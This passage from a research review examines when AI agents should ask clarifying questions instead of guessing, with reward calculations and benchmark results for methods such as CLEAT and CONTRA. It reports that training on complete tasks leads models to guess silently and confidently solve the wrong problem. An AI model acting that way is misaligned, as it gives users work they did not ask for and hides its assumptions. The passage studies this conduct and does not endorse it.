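False answers do more harm, because the agent acts on them. If the agent believes every answer, asking stops being worthwhile once about 23% of them are false.

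| Situation | Guess | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| Answers always correct, question costs 10 | 58 | 90 |
| Answers always correct, question costs 50 | 58 | 50 |
| Half of answers useless | 58 | 69 |
| 10% of answers false, agent believes them all | 58 | 76 |
| 40% of answers false, agent believes them all | 58 | 34 |
| 40% of answers false, agent knows how unreliable they are | 58 | 48 |

(False answers are equally likely here whichever format she wants, and a question costs 10 unless the row gives another cost.)

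In the last row, the agent sticks with PDF whatever the client says, because its own guess is more reliable than her answer. It loses only the 10 points deducted for asking, while an agent that believes her answer loses 24. An adversarial counterpart would be worse, since they could lie only on the questions that matter most.

Timing matters too, because an answer can lose value once the agent has built on a wrong guess.

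### Letting a model do the calculation

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models make this calculation before each question. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it considers the possible answers, revises its probabilities and works out how much better its decision would be. It then asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, or acts if there is no such question.

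One test was a game of twenty questions in which identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease was worth 10. The table gives the rewards for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simpler methods include asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model reaches a set level of confidence.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
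| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0.00 |

The simpler methods had an advantage because the researchers tried nine settings and reported the best one for each penalty for asking. But at the highest penalty, the best setting was never to ask. The new method could have matched that result by never asking either, so its negative score suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help.

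The calculation is only as accurate as the model's probabilities. Dong and colleagues found these to be reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases. In the stock example, an agent that is 95% sure will guess. If it is right only 70% of the time, it gets 58 points when it could have had 90.

The method also looks only one question ahead. In a HiL-Bench task with four hidden facts, a single answer barely improves the chance of passing, because the agent needs all four. A strict one-step calculation could therefore assign almost no value to the first question, and the agent would never start asking. Someone must also decide how much to penalize each question. Dong and colleagues penalize them all equally, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

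### Why training might teach models to guess

Training rewards can make guessing look better than it is. Suppose a right result earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and nobody answers the agent's questions. An agent that is 70% sure earns 0.7 on average by guessing and nothing by asking. Guessing would still earn more if the agent were only 5% sure.

Something similar can happen when people rate single replies. A finished report may look more helpful than a question about its format, and the rater never sees the client discover that the format is wrong.

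The argument holds only if training leaves out the rest of the conversation. If a simulated client instead answers the agent's questions and the reward depends on the final result, asking can lead to a higher reward than guessing.

Trinh and colleagues say that current training rewards completed tasks and preferred replies, but neither reward penalizes an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. They offer no evidence about how particular companies train their models. The best evidence for the explanation comes from small models whose training the researchers controlled.

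In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen3 in several ways. One version trained only on complete problems, with a reward for each correct answer. The researchers then gave every version 274 problems, each missing a fact needed for a unique answer. A higher score in the table means the model more often asked for the fact, gave an answer that depended on it, or said the problem couldn't be solved.

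| Training | Missing facts, 8B | Hard maths, 8B | Missing facts, 14B | Hard maths, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.8 | 37.1% | 29.2 | 43.3% |
| Correct answers only | 8.7 | 64.6% | 5.3 | 69.2% |
| Also rewarded for "I don't know" | 48.7 | 63.3% | 49.4 | 67.3% |
| Also rewarded for asking, conditional answers or abstaining | 51.7 | 64.2% | 57.2 | 69.6% |

Training on complete problems made both models much better at hard maths but much worse at handling missing facts. Each comparison starts from the same model, so this is good evidence that such training can cause models to guess.

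The last row shows Tong and colleagues' own method. They removed a fact from about 30% of the training problems and gave the model 1 point for asking about it, 0.6 for leaving the unknown as a variable in its answer, and 0.3 for declining to answer. The model lost 0.3 points for stating an assumption and 1 point for silently inventing a value. It kept nearly all of its gains in maths. But rewarding "I don't know" achieved most of the same improvement, so much of it came from learning to decline rather than to ask. GPT-5 also graded the replies using the same categories as the training reward, which favours their method.

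Other studies suggest the same, though they too are mostly about declining to answer. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) improved a 3-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for naming what was missing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for "I don't know" directly shifted the balance between accuracy and made-up answers.

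A better reward doesn't always work. The training runs in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) were inconclusive, and the paper describes one possible obstacle. Reinforcement learning often compares several replies to the same prompt and strengthens the better ones. If every reply is an answer and none abstains, a penalty for answering lowers all the scores equally, so the comparison stays the same. Similarly, if a model never asks questions, there may be none for training to reward.

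Training on complete tasks can probably teach small models to guess. Nobody outside the companies that build commercial agents knows how much of those agents' guessing comes from such training. Their instructions also affect how often they ask. In *HiL-Dynamics*, changing only the prompt and the tools made Codex ask about nine times as many questions.

### Rewarding questions that find a gap

To test whether a different reward would help, Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B on tasks from HiL-Bench. The model received 0.3 for each question about a hidden fact and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received the share of hidden facts it had asked about, from 0 to 1, but nothing for completing the task.

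On a task with four gaps, an agent that asks four good questions and no others scores 2.2. One that also asks twelve useless questions scores 1.0, and one that asks nothing scores 0.

The researchers trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, then compared each with the original model on 30 new tasks of both kinds. According to Trinh and colleagues' April summary, Ask-F1, which combines precision and recall, rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks. The trained versions also passed more of the tasks.

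Both precision and recall improved, so the model did more than ask more questions. This is more impressive because the reward encourages asking. With four gaps, a successful question gains 0.55 (0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward) and a failed one loses 0.1. Any question with more than about a 15% chance of success is therefore worth asking under this reward, which is a low threshold if a busy person has to answer.

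The version trained only on databases also got better at asking about programming, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence of a general ability to recognise when the model needs help. They may be right, but every task has missing information, so the model may simply have learned to expect it.

The researchers didn't train a comparison model on completed tasks alone, so some of the improvement could come from practice with the tools. The test also had only 30 tasks of each kind, so one extra pass raises the pass rate by more than three percentage points.

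### Comparing asking with carrying on

An agent that succeeds after asking a question might have succeeded without asking it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, addressed this in October by running the same agent several times from the same point in a conversation. In some runs the agent first asked a particular question, and in others it continued as it normally would. The difference in average results is the value of that question to that agent. If the agent succeeds in 80% of runs after asking and 50% otherwise, the question's value is 30 percentage points.

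How much an answer helps with a decision is different from how much it reveals. Suppose an agent must choose between two flights by the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user needs to arrive could settle the choice, whereas asking which airline she prefers would reveal something about her but wouldn't help the agent choose.

The value of a question also depends on what the agent does with the answer. In one example, a user asked for "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained agent copied this phrase into a search, which failed, while the trained agent found a suitable itinerary. An agent that misuses an answer can do worse than if it hadn't asked, even when asking carries no penalty.

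CLEAT uses these comparisons to train a small controller that predicts the value of each possible question. The agent also learns from the results of the runs, and the researchers measure the values again as it improves. In use, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero.

The table compares three versions of Qwen3 4B. GRPO is a standard training method that reinforces the highest-scoring runs. IN3 includes both vague and complete instructions, so a model that always asks a question does badly on the complete ones.

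| Measure | Untrained | GRPO | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked or proceeded correctly (IN3) | 65.7% | 66.1% | 84.0% |
| Missing details recovered, weighted by importance (IN3) | 54.3% | 53.7% | 67.6% |
| Every missing point settled (AskMind) | 24.2% | 24.0% | 34.9% |
| Correct answers (AskMind) | 38.7% | 39.7% | 48.4% |
| Travel planning score | 26.7% | 42.3% | 63.7% |

CLEAT had the highest average in all ten of the study's main comparisons, though in some the lead was small enough to be due to chance. On IN3, the next-best model, which was trained on example conversations, made the right choice 77.5% of the time. Qwen3 14B, a larger model without this training, did so 70.1% of the time, so its size did not make up for the lack of training.

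These results are good evidence that CLEAT was better at asking clarifying questions. It asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions, more than the other methods plotted, but asking more often could not by itself have raised its accuracy on a set that also includes complete instructions. It also recovered more of the missing details, though it still left something unresolved in about two thirds of the AskMind tasks.

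GRPO improved travel planning but hardly changed how the agent handled missing information. Rewarding results may therefore not be enough to teach this skill, even when a simulated user can answer the agent's questions. However, the training scores on IN3 and AskMind also gave credit for resolving missing details, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding finished tasks.

CLEAT's estimates leave out most of the burden that questions place on the user. Huang and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking only where the test specifies one. Training an agent this way does little to discourage questions that help only slightly.

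### Asking only when the program would change

CONTRA, a method from October, discards questions whose answers wouldn't change the program and needs no training. Fang and colleagues tested it on ClarifyCodeBench, which they released in July.

Fang and colleagues made that test by deleting facts from programming problems. If the model asks for a deleted fact, a scripted user supplies it. If the model asks about something else, the user replies that the point isn't ambiguous. The problems need an average of 1.65 questions each, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, or 0.24 in reasoning mode, and GPT-5 asked 0.70. Models found missing units and rounding rules much more often than missing tie-breaking rules.

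Some of the deleted facts may not have been worth asking about. In one problem, the program has to handle a stack of 100 cards. The researchers deleted a sentence saying that the stack is never empty, and the model's program failed because it started with an empty stack. But the remaining text still said that there were 100 cards, so the model needed to read more carefully rather than ask a question.

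CONTRA first drops possible questions that are irrelevant or that the instructions already answer. For each of the rest, it writes three programs that assume one plausible answer and three that assume another, then runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if at least two programs in each group agree on an output and the two groups' outputs differ. After each reply from the user, it decides which of the remaining questions still need asking, up to a limit of five.

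One problem in the test asks for "the square of A + B". With A = 2 and B = 3, the result is 25 if the program squares the sum and 7 if it squares only A. Because the results differ, a question about which is meant passes CONTRA's check. But nearly everyone would mean the square of the sum, and an agent that was 99% sure of that should usually continue without asking. The check can show that the answer to a question matters, but it doesn't weigh how likely each answer is or how serious a mistake would be.

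The next table compares CONTRA with a plain instruction to either ask a question or write the code. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with a total of 463 hidden facts, although the 419 tasks contain 690.

| Model | Questions, plain instruction | Useful | Questions, CONTRA | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 320 | 66 | 442 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | 118 | 70 | 339 | 170 |
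| Grok 4.5 | 177 | 74 | 462 | 169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 329 | 147 | 349 | 205 |

Gemini asked better questions, finding 58 more facts with only 20 more questions. GPT-5.5 mainly asked more questions, and the share that were useful fell from 59% to 50%. Across the four models, CONTRA increased the number of questions by 69% and nearly doubled the number of useful ones.

CONTRA rarely asked questions when users had left nothing out. With the smaller model Qwen3.8-27B, it asked a question on 5% of complete tasks, the same rate as Claude Code. It found 21% of the missing facts, compared with 6% for Claude Code.

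Reconsidering the remaining questions after each reply mattered more than running the programs. GPT-5-mini's combined score for precision and recall fell by nearly 9 points without that step, compared with about 3 points when the programs were not run.

The better questions hardly improved the code. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of programs worked, compared with 62.5% under the plain instruction and 64.0% with the best rival method. With Gemini, 57.3% worked, compared with 56.1% under the plain instruction, which was the best rival there. Perhaps the models had already guessed many of the facts correctly, or had seen the original public problems in training. Either way, many of the extra questions probably had little value in this test, even though they counted as useful.

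When a mistake is easy to undo, an agent can guess and tell the user what it assumed. Fang and colleagues built a plugin for Claude Code that lists such decisions after the work is done. On 40 small programming tasks, 46.3% of reported decisions explained what was unspecified, what the agent chose and what else it could have done, up from 2.9%. No developers took part, so the study doesn't show whether people would read the list or catch more wrong guesses.

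### When every answer is true

All three interventions used cooperative simulated users. The simulated human in HiL-Bench and the scripted user in ClarifyCodeBench always give the correct fact. Some of CLEAT's simulated users start with a mistaken belief, but the study doesn't test users who deliberately give false answers. A model trained this way could learn to ask good questions but also to believe every answer it gets.

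In the stock example, that habit is worth 90 points with an honest client and 34 with one who gives a false answer 40% of the time. Researchers could test for the habit by making a known share of the simulated answers false and giving the agent other evidence to check them against. A model that had learned to judge the value of a question would ask less often as the answers became less reliable, or check them before acting.
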